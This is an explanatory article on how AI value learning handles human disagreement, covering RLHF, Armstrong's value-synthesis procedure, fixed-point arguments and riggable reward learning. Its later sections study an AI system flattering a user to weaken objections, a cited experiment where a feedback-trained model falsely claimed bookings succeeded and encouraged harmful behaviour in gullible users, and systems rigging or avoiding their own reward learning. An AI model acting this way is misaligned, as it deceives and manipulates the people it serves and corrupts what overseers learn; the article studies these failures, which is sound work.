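# Persistent human disagreement about values, and how AI alignment should treat it

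## Value learning and the kinds of disagreement it meets

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Part of this work is writing value specifications, which are explicit statements of what a person or group wants that a system could act on, such as a mathematical function or a page of principles in plain English. A person may reject a specification of their own values, perhaps even every specification a machine could propose. People who accept a description of themselves may still want different things from one another. How a system should respond depends on which of these disagreements it faces, but the usual training methods do not distinguish between them.

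### Reward functions and value learning

The most familiar value specification in machine learning is the reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number that the system tries to maximize. For a cleaning robot, the rule might be one point for every piece of litter that goes into the bin. This rule is easy to write, but the robot could collect points all day by emptying the bin and filling it again. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, observe that designers often write simple reward functions by hand, and that the systems sometimes behave in undesired ways because the function does not match the operator's true goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published a report by Nate Soares on this worry. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a superintelligent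 machine would act as its programming dictates, and the formal specification could match human intentions poorly.

Soares's report discusses value learning, in which a system infers the specification from what people do, say or choose, instead of people writing it by hand. The aim can be modest, but the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a system that learns a utility function (a function that scores each outcome by how much someone wants it) capturing what humans care about. Such a system could do better for people than they could do themselves, whereas one that only imitates them can at best match them.

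Behaviour is the obvious evidence to learn values from, and inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from it. A man who says he wants to save money but buys a new phone every year may care more about phones than about savings, or he may care about savings and be bad at acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer has to infer both the reward function and the "planner", the procedure that turns the man's wants into actions. Without assumptions about the planner, his behaviour is compatible with any reward function. It even fits the theory that he hates phones and reliably does the opposite of what he wants.

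Most work therefore assumes that people choose well, apart from random error. But Li (2026), in the policy brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that what people say they prefer can differ from what they do, and that circumstances can push people into actions that do not match their values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people also care about many things they never get the chance to act on, so a system has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample. The technical paper *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that no known proposal addresses the value learning problem as a whole.

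### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Chatbot developers mostly take a more direct route and ask people which of two answers they prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check, but it remains the main tool where quality is a matter of preference.

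To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a has a score of 3 and b a score of 2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in a hundred will choose a. A difference of 2 raises the figure to 88, and a difference of 0 gives an even split. Training infers the scores from recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to it. With scores of 3 and 2, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater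 chose b. The training procedure adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all the choices.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, which matters a good deal for objections. If a has a score of 13 and b a score of 12, or if the scores are −47 and −48, the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73 in a hundred. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether people like both answers or loathe both. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of utility. Economists have long worked with the same limit. The textbook chapter *Utility-based Choice Theory* explains that utility has no zero point and that only differences between options count.

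Sometimes this blindness is useful. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting expert judgements of aesthetic quality. When experts scored each item from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. When they compared items in pairs, each expert's ranking was somewhat closer to the consensus (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for the scores). A rater who marks everything down by a point is like a milder version of someone who objects to everything, and comparing items cancels out that severity. The experts also differed in how widely they spread their scores, with the share at the very ends of the scale ranging from 10% to 81%.

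The formula is simple because it relies on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences form a consistent order, so that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c; a single number per answer determines these preferences; only differences between the numbers matter; and each comparison is independent of the others and of who makes it. The last assumption rules out lasting differences between raters. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

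### Three disagreements

Suppose a hospital uses software to draft a statement of what each patient wants from treatment. According to one statement, the patient would accept two more weeks in bed for a better chance of walking unaided. Three different things can go wrong with this statement.

The patient may read the statement and reject it, disagreeing with the specification proposed for them. The software may have got the patient wrong, in which case the hospital should welcome the objection as a correction. But the statement could also be accurate and unwelcome. Psychologists use the word reactance for the urge to resist something that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose, and being told by a machine what one values seems likely to trigger it. The refusal alone does not show which of these has happened. Contradictions within a person's values are another reason to expect objections.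 Stuart Armstrong's *resolving human values completely and adequately* (2018) sets the task of extracting one consistent reward function from a single person's contradictory values, and any consistent result has to give up something that the person holds.

Or the patient may agree on Monday and disagree on Friday, though the question and prognosis are the same. The patient is then disagreeing with their own earlier answer. Reward learning leaves little room for this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes it for assuming that preferences stay fixed and do not depend on context. The standard models treat a change of answer as random error around a fixed preference.

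Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that this is often the wrong description. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, may form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or may have a preference that they would express again next month. Their most striking example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which one rater scored the same exchange ("Hello", followed by a routine greeting) at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to believe that the rater had any preference to measure. The researchers sorted 44 exact repeats from PRISM by type and put 25 under no opinion and 14 under opinions formed on the spot. They had chosen those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the figures don't show how often people contradict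 themselves.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful requests are, gives a better idea of how often a person's answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of requests that they judged to have the same meaning in different words. The same rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Three pairs are weak evidence for a general rate, and people's consistency across wordings may differ from their consistency over time.

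Finally, two patients with the same illness may each be clear and consistent about what they want, yet want different things. Such disagreement between people appears wherever developers collect comparisons. In its account of preference data, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable raters may disagree. Not all such differences concern values. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks will not expose this, because each rater can keep to their own reading for years. A stable disagreement, one that reappears when the same people answer again, is therefore good evidence of a real difference between them, but that difference may be in how they understand a word.

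A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices can easily fail to distinguish raters who choose inconsistently from raters who disagree with each other. Suppose a hundred raters compare two answers, a and b. In one case, nobody has an opinion and everybody picks at random. In the other, the raters form two camps of fifty, one with a score difference of 2 in favour of a and the other with a difference of 2 in favour of b. Both cases produce an even split on average, so the reward model learns a difference of zero, as though the whole group were indifferent. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Random pickers would repeat their earlier choice half the time, while members of the two camps would repeat theirs about 79% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. Ordinary datasets seldom include a second round. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports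 a proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone do not reveal the mix of preferences behind them, and that identifying this mix requires rankings of three or more answers.

Pooling also settles a political question without anyone deciding it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard method can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking for the group. Researchers who want to make that step explicit speak of aggregation rules or pluralistic alignment. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, defines pluralistic alignment as aligning AI systems with diverse human values, perspectives and preferences.

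### Two senses of "constant"

A constant objection carries a good deal of information in one sense of the word, though none in another.

If a patient objects equally to every treatment plan, his doctor learns from the objection that he is unhappy, but not which plan to choose. Suppose that without the objection he would score surgery 6, tablets 4 and physiotherapy 3. Subtracting 5 from each for his dislike of treatment gives 1, −1 and −2, which leaves the order of the plans and the differences between them unchanged.

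An objection that falls equally on every treatment plan can still be a reason not to treat. Suppose leaving the patient alone scores 0 and he has no objection to it. Then all three plans beat doing nothing before the subtraction, but only surgery does afterwards. The objection drops out of the decision entirely only if it falls equally on every option open to the doctor, including doing nothing. In value learning, the counterpart of doing nothing is proposing no specification. Constant rejection, in the strict sense, means objecting equally strongly to every specification in every circumstance the system could bring about. Someone who would be content if the system proposed nothing does not meet that definition.

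A patient who always refuses blood transfusion also makes a constant judgement, but it is constant across occasions, not across plans. Suppose that surgery with transfusion would otherwise score 7 and surgery without it 6, so that the formula gives a 73% chance of her preferring the first. If her refusal takes 20 points from any plan that involves blood, that chance falls to almost zero. Because her refusal never changes, her doctors can plan around it months ahead. A hospital that discarded all "constant" objections as uninformative, including hers, would lose the most reliable information it had about her.

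The two properties vary independently. The man who objects to every plan may do so every day of his life, or only when he is tired. He may also object to some plans more strongly than others. If he minds a plan less when he has helped to write it, or when a nurse presents it instead of the software, his objection is a varying rejection, meaning that its strength depends on which specification is offered, or on how, when or by whom. The hospital can then weaken his objection, though it is not obvious that it should use every method that would work.

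All this leaves three questions for anyone who builds a system to learn what people value.

1. Do people who reject every specification of their values exist? Comparisons between specifications cannot settle this, because an objection of equal strength to both sides cancels out. The evidence has to come from asking people whether they accept a given description of themselves, and from varying the description.
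2. Is their rejection stable, or would the same people answer differently next month, or to a different messenger?
3. What should a system do about objections that stay the same whatever it does, and about objections that depend on what it does?

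## Theory for one person: objecting to every specification

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a person who denies whatever a machine computes about their values. The brief description comes near the end of *resolving human values completely and adequately*, which sets out a long procedure for turning one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. The procedure copes with most kinds of inner conflict but has trouble with such a person.

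### Armstrong's procedure

The system starts from statements that the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It gives each statement a weight, roughly from 0 to 100, for how strongly the person holds it. It also works out an endorsement between −1 and 1, which measures how far the statement approves or disapproves of a particular reward. Then it adds everything up:

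total reward = the sum, over all statements and rewards, of weight × endorsement × reward

In Armstrong's example, someone who always indulges in bacon gets a bacon reward of 1 and a slimness reward of 0, and someone who never indulges gets the reverse. Suppose the bacon statement has a weight of 40 and the slimness statement 60, and each fully endorses its own reward. (All worked numbers in this section are illustrative.) Always eating bacon scores 40 and never eating it scores 60. Eating bacon only on Sundays might give 0.6 of the pleasure and keep 0.7 of the slimness, for a score of 24 + 42 = 66, so the two contradictory values lead to a compromise.

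Someone who thinks "I'm not worried about my weight" wants slimness to stop counting, but doesn't want to be fat. Armstrong therefore lets disapproval reduce a reward's weight to zero but no further. If the slimness reward starts with a weight of 60 and that thought has a weight of 80, the reward's weight becomes 0. Plain subtraction would give −20, and the system would then try to make the person fat.

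People have not yet formed opinions on some questions. Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if they first hear that lazy people use it to cheat, and favour it if they first hear that efficient people use it to optimise. The system could produce either opinion by choosing which description to give first. To prevent this, Armstrong has the system estimate what the person would come to think in futures where it does not unduly influence them, and average over those futures. He says the exact definition of these futures is vitally important, but leaves it open.

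People also hold values about their values, and these can be circular, as when two values each fully oppose the other. Armstrong's method still gives such values definite weights. It takes them one at a time and adjusts each according to the ones before it. Suppose the two values start with weights of 10 and 6. If the stronger goes first, it keeps its 10 and the other drops to 0. If the weaker goes first, it keeps its 6 and the stronger drops to 4. Averaging over both orders gives final weights of 7 and 3.

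Finally, Armstrong allows people to have views about the procedure itself, which causes difficulty because such a view can concern the result. In one of his examples, a person wants to agree with the reward function that the system computes. Suppose the system expects one of the person's values to end up with a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and so uses 5. Either way, the person's weight will differ from the system's by 5. A system that tried to satisfy the wish for agreement would have a reason to push the person towards 5.

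### The person who denies the result

The opposite case is a person who wants to disagree. Armstrong thinks many people would declare on principle that their reward function was not the computed one. He represents this attitude as one more value, whose content is that the procedure computes the person's values incorrectly. Averaging over orders cannot settle it. The system can reduce the weight of the bacon value or the slimness value, but this value is an objection to the final total, whatever that total is. If the system changes the total to please the person, they will object to the new one.

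Armstrong's answer is tentative, and he says he is unsure whether the problem matters much. If the person will disagree equally no matter what, the system may as well ignore the disagreement. If they disagree more in some circumstances than in others, the system can try to keep the disagreement low, weighing this against the person's other values.

Armstrong described the objector differently in a 2019 research agenda for building one person's preferences into a utility function. In this version, almost everybody has a weak tendency to reject imposed values. The person now objects to the way the system imposed the result on them, and may have nothing against the result itself. Armstrong compares this to what he calls a gratification, a preference about how one achieves something, such as wanting to win a game by a clever move and not merely to win it.

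Under this 2019 revision, most objections are varying rejections, so Armstrong's 2018 advice to ignore equal rejections applies to few people. Someone who denies the result whatever it is comes close to constant rejection, but someone who dislikes having a result imposed might accept the same reward function after helping to write it, an idea Armstrong credits to Tim Genewein. Armstrong also wonders about subtly steering people towards acceptance, which raises separate questions about manipulation. He offers no data for either estimate of how common the objection is.

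The advice may also conflict with his own standard of success. He asks for an "adequate" reward function, meaning one that is not disastrous by the person's current values and that is strongly influenced by each strong value unless the person's other values firmly oppose it. If a person objects equally strongly to every specification, the objection has no influence on which one is chosen. Whether this violates the standard depends on whether the objection can influence anything else.

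### When an equal objection drops out

An equal objection to every specification can determine whether the system should act at all, like the patient's dislike of every treatment plan. Suppose specification A is worth 6 to the person, specification B is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 3. The person objects to both specifications with a strength of 4, but not to inaction. The objection lowers A to 2 and B to 1, so A is still better than B but worse than doing nothing. Uncertainty about whether a specification will work does not change the penalty, so if A has only an even chance of working, the objection still lowers its expected worth by 4.

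If the person objected to inaction just as strongly, perhaps because they resent being left without help, inaction would fall to −1 and A would lead again. The penalty doesn't affect the ranking only when it applies to every available option. If the penalty doesn't apply to inaction, any objection stronger than 3 rules out both specifications.

Whoever draws up the list of options therefore decides whether the objection counts. If a hospital has already bought its software and is now choosing the settings, it can truthfully tell a patient who objects to the software under every setting that the objection doesn't affect this choice, though it could have affected the decision to buy.

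An equal objection can also change the choice if it comes up more often under one option than another. If the person minds every interview with the system by 1 point, and A takes three interviews to set up while B takes one, then A drops from 6 to 3 and B drops from 5 to 4, so B wins.

Armstrong suggests trading value against objection when the objections are unequal. If the person objects to A with strength 4 and to B with strength 1, perhaps because B uses their own words, A scores 2 and B scores 4, which also beats inaction. The system therefore chooses B, giving up one point of value to avoid three points of objection.

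Measuring the objection is harder. Comparisons between A and B cannot reveal a penalty that falls on both, but comparisons with "none of these" can reveal part of it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person with no objection would pick A over inaction about 95% of the time, since A scores 3 points higher. With the penalty, A scores 1 point lower than inaction and the figure drops to 27%. But a net score of 2 could mean a good specification and a strong objection, or a poor specification and no objection. The system needs only the net score to decide whether to act. To find out whether the person rejects specifications as such, a researcher would have to compare the same arrangement under two conditions, such as a treatment plan the software proposes and an identical one the patient requested unprompted. If the objection also falls on inaction, no comparison among the available options can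 reveal it, but it doesn't affect the choice among them either.

### Announcements a person could accept

So far the strength of the objection has been a given number, but in practice a person answers after hearing the specification, and the answer may depend on what they heard. Economic forecasts raise the same problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount how Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, which can alter what happens. They asked when a public prediction can still come true after everyone has reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts that year, since a published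 poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

Their solution treats the reaction as a function f. If the forecast is x, the outcome is f(x), and the forecast comes true when f(x) = x. Such an x is called a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one exists if the outcomes lie in a bounded range and f is continuous, which means that its graph has no jumps. For a single number between 0 and 1, Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The graph of f begins on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

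The argument also applies to announced values. Suppose the system announces that a person gives a share w of importance to slimness and the rest to bacon. The person replies with their own share, f(w), and accepts the announcement if the two shares are equal. A contrarian who always replies 1 − w answers 0.8 with 0.2, but he answers 0.5 with 0.5 and so accepts it. If the gap between announcement and reply measures the strength of his objection, that strength falls from 1 at the ends of the scale to 0 in the middle. This makes his a varying rejection, even though he rejects every announcement except 0.5.

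Another person replies w + 0.1 to any announcement w up to 0.5, and w − 0.1 to any announcement above it. She answers 0.5 with 0.6, and 0.51 with 0.41. No announcement will satisfy her, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply because her reply jumps at 0.5. The jump is plausible, since 0.5 is where "you care more about bacon" turns into "you care more about slimness". Her objection has a strength of 0.1 whatever the system announces.

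These two cases point to a general limit on constant rejection. A person who replies on a bounded scale, and whose replies change gradually, accepts at least one announcement, so they cannot object equally strongly to all of them. The theorem covers many weights at once, and therefore whole specifications. To reject everything equally, a person needs a sudden jump in their replies, a scale without limits (someone who always wants slightly more than the last offer can object forever), or a refusal that is not on the scale at all. Someone who says "Don't tell me what I value" is refusing in this last way. They are not proposing a different weight, so the theorem does not apply. Armstrong's objector of 2019, who dislikes having values imposed, sounds much like this.

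An acceptable announcement may exist and still be hard to find. A system that starts at 0.8 and keeps announcing the contrarian's last reply will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Repetition works with a milder contrarian who replies 0.6 − 0.5w. Starting from 0.8, the announcements run 0.2, 0.5, 0.35, 0.425, and close in on 0.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem for prediction models that developers keep retraining on data influenced by the models' own predictions. Under certain conditions on how the developers measure error, the retraining settles down if the model's predictions affect the data weakly enough. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to calculate the fixed point, a forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Forecasters may therefore be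 unable to discover a correct public prediction even when one exists.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon misapplied the fixed-point theorem, because his proof depends on a claim about how people react, which mathematics cannot establish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. The 1982 criticism seems especially strong when the subject is one person's values. In an election, the combined response of millions of voters can be smooth even if each changes their mind abruptly, but one person's response to a description of herself is not averaged with anyone else's.

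*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) offers a way around jumps. If a system may choose its predictions partly at random, it can always make them match the outcomes on average, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within bounds. For the woman whose reply jumps at 0.5, it could announce 0.50 half the time and 0.52 the other half, and she would reply 0.60 and 0.42 respectively. The announcements and the replies both average 0.51, but she rejects both announcements. Perdomo warns that such predictions can be undesirable, since they can pass demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Matching on average, which may be enough for polling, doesn't help a patient who wants the software to describe her correctly.

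Acceptance also doesn't show that a specification was right before it was announced. Suppose the contrarian gave slimness a weight of 0.8 before anyone spoke to him. He will still accept only an announcement of 0.5. A very suggestible person adopts whatever weight they hear, so they accept every announcement. Palacio-Vera finds something similar in a model of crowds. When everyone copies what they expect others to do, and everyone believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. The analogy is loose, since his crowds respond to one another as well as to the forecast, but it suggests that ready agreement is weak evidence about what a person valued beforehand.

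Training a system to predict accurately does not guarantee that it will announce a fixed point either. Suppose it announces the probability p that someone will order a salad, and hearing this makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The fixed point is 50%, because a person who hears that number orders salad half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to 90%, so the prediction is wrong, but its average squared error is only 0.10. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under relatively mild assumptions, the prediction with the best expected score is almost surely not a fixed point.

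### Is the refusal a value or a reflex?

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is private prediction, meaning prediction that is not announced. A forecaster who knew what would happen without an announcement, and how people would react to one, could work out what would happen after it. Private prediction is harder for values than they had reason to expect.

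As the example of the man who buys a new phone every year showed, any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves this in one line, using a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. Guessing the wrong reward function can lead to a large loss. Whatever policy a system follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

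When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together, and they find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. These include a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, and a person who wants to do exactly what they do and does it flawlessly. A sensible explanation takes more code because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Every sensible explanation can also be reversed by adding two minus signs, which makes the program barely longer. "She wants this and pursues it fairly well" then becomes "she wants the opposite and pursues it backwards".

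The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and the argument that sensible explanations are longer is informal. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's plain-language version, the proof also concerns only one particular measure of simplicity, so it suggests, but does not show, that the simplicity penalties in everyday machine learning would fail as well.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent with two buttons. The agent keeps pressing the first until an outside observer presses a third button, and then it switches to the second. If the observer presses again, the agent switches back. The agent may want to press the first button, with the observer overriding its wishes as coercive brain surgery might. It is just as possible that the agent wants to press the second, and that the observer is freeing it from something like a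 tiresome social obligation. Or the agent may be perfectly rational throughout, with the observer changing which button it enjoys.

A machine that tells a person what he values is in the position of the observer. Suppose a man has eaten salads for months. A machine tells him that he values slimness, and he orders bacon. The announcement may have provoked him into acting against his own wishes. Or he may have been eating salads to please his family, and realized it only when he heard the machine's description of him. Or he may care about not doing what a machine says he will do, which would make bacon the better meal for him now. What he ate before and after the announcement is consistent with all three explanations.

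The uncertainty affects the decision once the system has the option of leaving the person alone. Specification A is again worth 6, and inaction 3. If the man's "no" expresses a value, the penalty of 4 applies, so A is worth 2 and the system should do nothing. If the "no" is a reflex, like flinching from an injection one has asked for, there is no penalty, and inaction leaves him 3 points worse off than A would. A system that maximises expected worth would override him unless it was at least 75% confident that he meant it. At 70%, A's expected worth is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2, slightly more than inaction. A modest suspicion that people refuse by reflex could therefore justify ignoring many sincere refusals.

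Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a value or a mistake, which it cannot learn from observation. Armstrong explains his own choice in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He locates preferences in people's internal models, meaning that people prefer whichever option they think of as better when they picture the alternatives. When what they say differs from what they picture, he goes by what they picture. A refusal would then express a value if the person pictures being told as something bad, but would be a reflex if they say no while picturing the whole outcome, including being told, as good.

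This criterion is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can yet read such pictures from a brain. The obvious substitute is to ask people, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with something as slight as the order of the questions. A further difficulty, peculiar to this case, is that "That was only a reflex" is another description of the person by a machine, and someone who rejects such descriptions will probably reject this one.

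People distinguish one another's values from their slips, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions which they did not get from observation alone. In a discussion under Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that a few obvious assumptions might be enough. The commenter's example was someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, which refutes the theory that they want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to rule out but that a vast number remain, and that anyone who supplied enough constraints would in effect be writing the reward function by hand. When someone rejects every description of their values, the commenter's approach rules out the idea that they secretly long for one, but it does not show whether they refuse out of resentment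 or reflex, because both are ordinary in people.

### Are there true values to deny?

Asking whether a refusal expresses a value or a reflex assumes that there is a fact about what the person values. The same commenter doubted that there is, arguing that people weren't built from a planner and a reward function, so no way of dividing a person into the two is the true one, though some are more useful than others. Armstrong comes close to this position in his 2019 agenda, where he describes the utility function as something to construct and thinks it dangerous to assume that it already exists to be discovered. A reader of the agenda told him more bluntly that once a system has a method for modelling people, there are no "actual preferences" left to check it against, and that the task was always to model people as they want to be modelled.

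If this is right, people have no true values to deny. The objection "You have computed my values wrongly" then resembles a sitter's complaint about a portrait. No portrait is the true one, but some are better than others, and the sitter's opinion is relevant to judging which. The system can also include the objection in its model. A model in which a woman prefers A and hates being told so will predict her behaviour better than one that includes only her preference for A. She may reject that description too, and her rejection would fit it. This ought to worry the designers, because if every denial counts as confirmation of the model, she has no way to tell them that it is wrong about A.

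The portrait view also needs a standard for judging which models of a person's values are better. Predictive accuracy is not enough, because the rival explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof all predict the same behaviour. The person's approval works for most people, but someone who objects equally to every model lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the choice depends on whatever else the designers count. Armstrong's test of adequacy is at least usable here, because it requires strong values to show in the result but does not require proof that they are the true ones. If a patient strongly minds being told what she values, a system could meet that test by showing her fewer descriptions of her values, or none.

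## Theory of influence: lowering objections without manipulating people

If a patient objects to descriptions of her values, a system can adapt to her by showing her fewer of them, or it can change her so that she minds them less. A system that follows Armstrong's advice to limit varying rejection gains whenever an objection weakens, whatever the cause.

### The cheapest way to weaken an objection

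Take specification A again, worth 6 to a man who objects to it with a strength of 4, when doing nothing is worth 3. Suppose the system has two ways to cut his objection to 1. It can consult him, letting him question the draft and change it, which costs 1 in time and effort. Or it can flatter him, telling him that only an unusually thoughtful person would hold such values, which costs 0.1. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

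consultation: 6 − 1 − 1 = 4

flattery: 6 − 1 − 0.1 = 4.9

Both score higher than doing nothing, and flattery scores highest, by 0.9. The system chooses flattery, though nobody told it to, because its designers counted a weaker objection as a gain without considering how it became weaker. They could penalize flattery by more than 0.9, but the system would then need a way to recognize it. They would also need penalties for leaving out the unwelcome parts of the draft and for asking late in the evening, when the man is too tired to argue.

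Models can learn such shortcuts from training alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They tended to give bad ratings to replies that admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip because of the weather. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use. Even when the researchers made only 2% of the users gullible or over-dependent, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others proper advice. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with a second model helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler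 manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn which users are easy to sway, but because language models played the users, it does not show how many real people are.

### Learning processes that a system can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalize the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider a system that learns a reward function while already acting to collect reward. Its actions affect how much reward it gets and can also affect which reward function it learns.

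A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that takes the system's whole history of actions and observations and gives each candidate reward function a probability. The process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come from facts about the environment that the system can discover but not change:

P(reward function given history) = the sum, over all possible environments, of P(reward function given environment) × P(environment given history)

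The history appears only in the second factor. The system can learn which environment it is in, but its actions don't affect which reward function is right for that environment.

A learning process is riggable if the system's choice of actions can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because it learns about a fixed fact, and no one can plan to shift their own beliefs about a fixed fact in a chosen direction on average. But some unriggable processes are still influenceable.

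The paper's running example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child would get 10 if banking turns out to be the right career and 1 if medicine does. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. What kind of learning this is depends on what the child knows beforehand:

- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, asking either parent reveals a fact about the family. The process is uninfluenceable.
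- If the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable. But the parents may disagree, and then the answer depends on whom the child asks, so the process is influenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing the parent. The process is riggable.

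Now suppose that the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. A child who knows both answers will still ask her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father gives only 1. But asking the father would have been better by either standard. The child would have had 10 points instead of 9 if judged as a banker, and 1 instead of 0 if judged as a doctor. The child accepts a certain loss by both standards to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and his co-authors prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a loss, and that every riggable process does under some relabelling of its reward functions.

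Unriggable processes also have faults. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it may reverse the rule so that it gets the point if its side loses. Either way, the toss is equally likely to make the program's reward depend on a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function, given a large enough set of possible environments. But the counterpart leads to the same best behaviour, so the program would still lose on purpose.

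The flattery example has the same structure as the example of the child who knows both answers. The system can predict that the man will accept the specification if flattered and reject it if it is presented plainly. If the system treats whichever answer it gets as the truth about his values, it can determine his answer by choosing the presentation. It would flatter him even if he disliked flattery regardless of his view of the specification, just as the child gives something up to ask the mother.

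A system may also avoid asking. In a small simulation of the career example, both parents would say "doctor", and the learning program had this information. Until it asked, though, its rule weighted the two careers equally, which assigned a value of 4.9 to collecting the banker's money and less than 1 to a doctor's career. The program collected the money without asking and scored −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. A system that predicts a patient will object has a similar reason to delay asking.

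### Which version of the person counts

The career example assumes that the mother and father have fixed answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of making decisions one step at a time, so that the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgement. Each action can change both the world and that state, and the person may judge the same action differently in different states.

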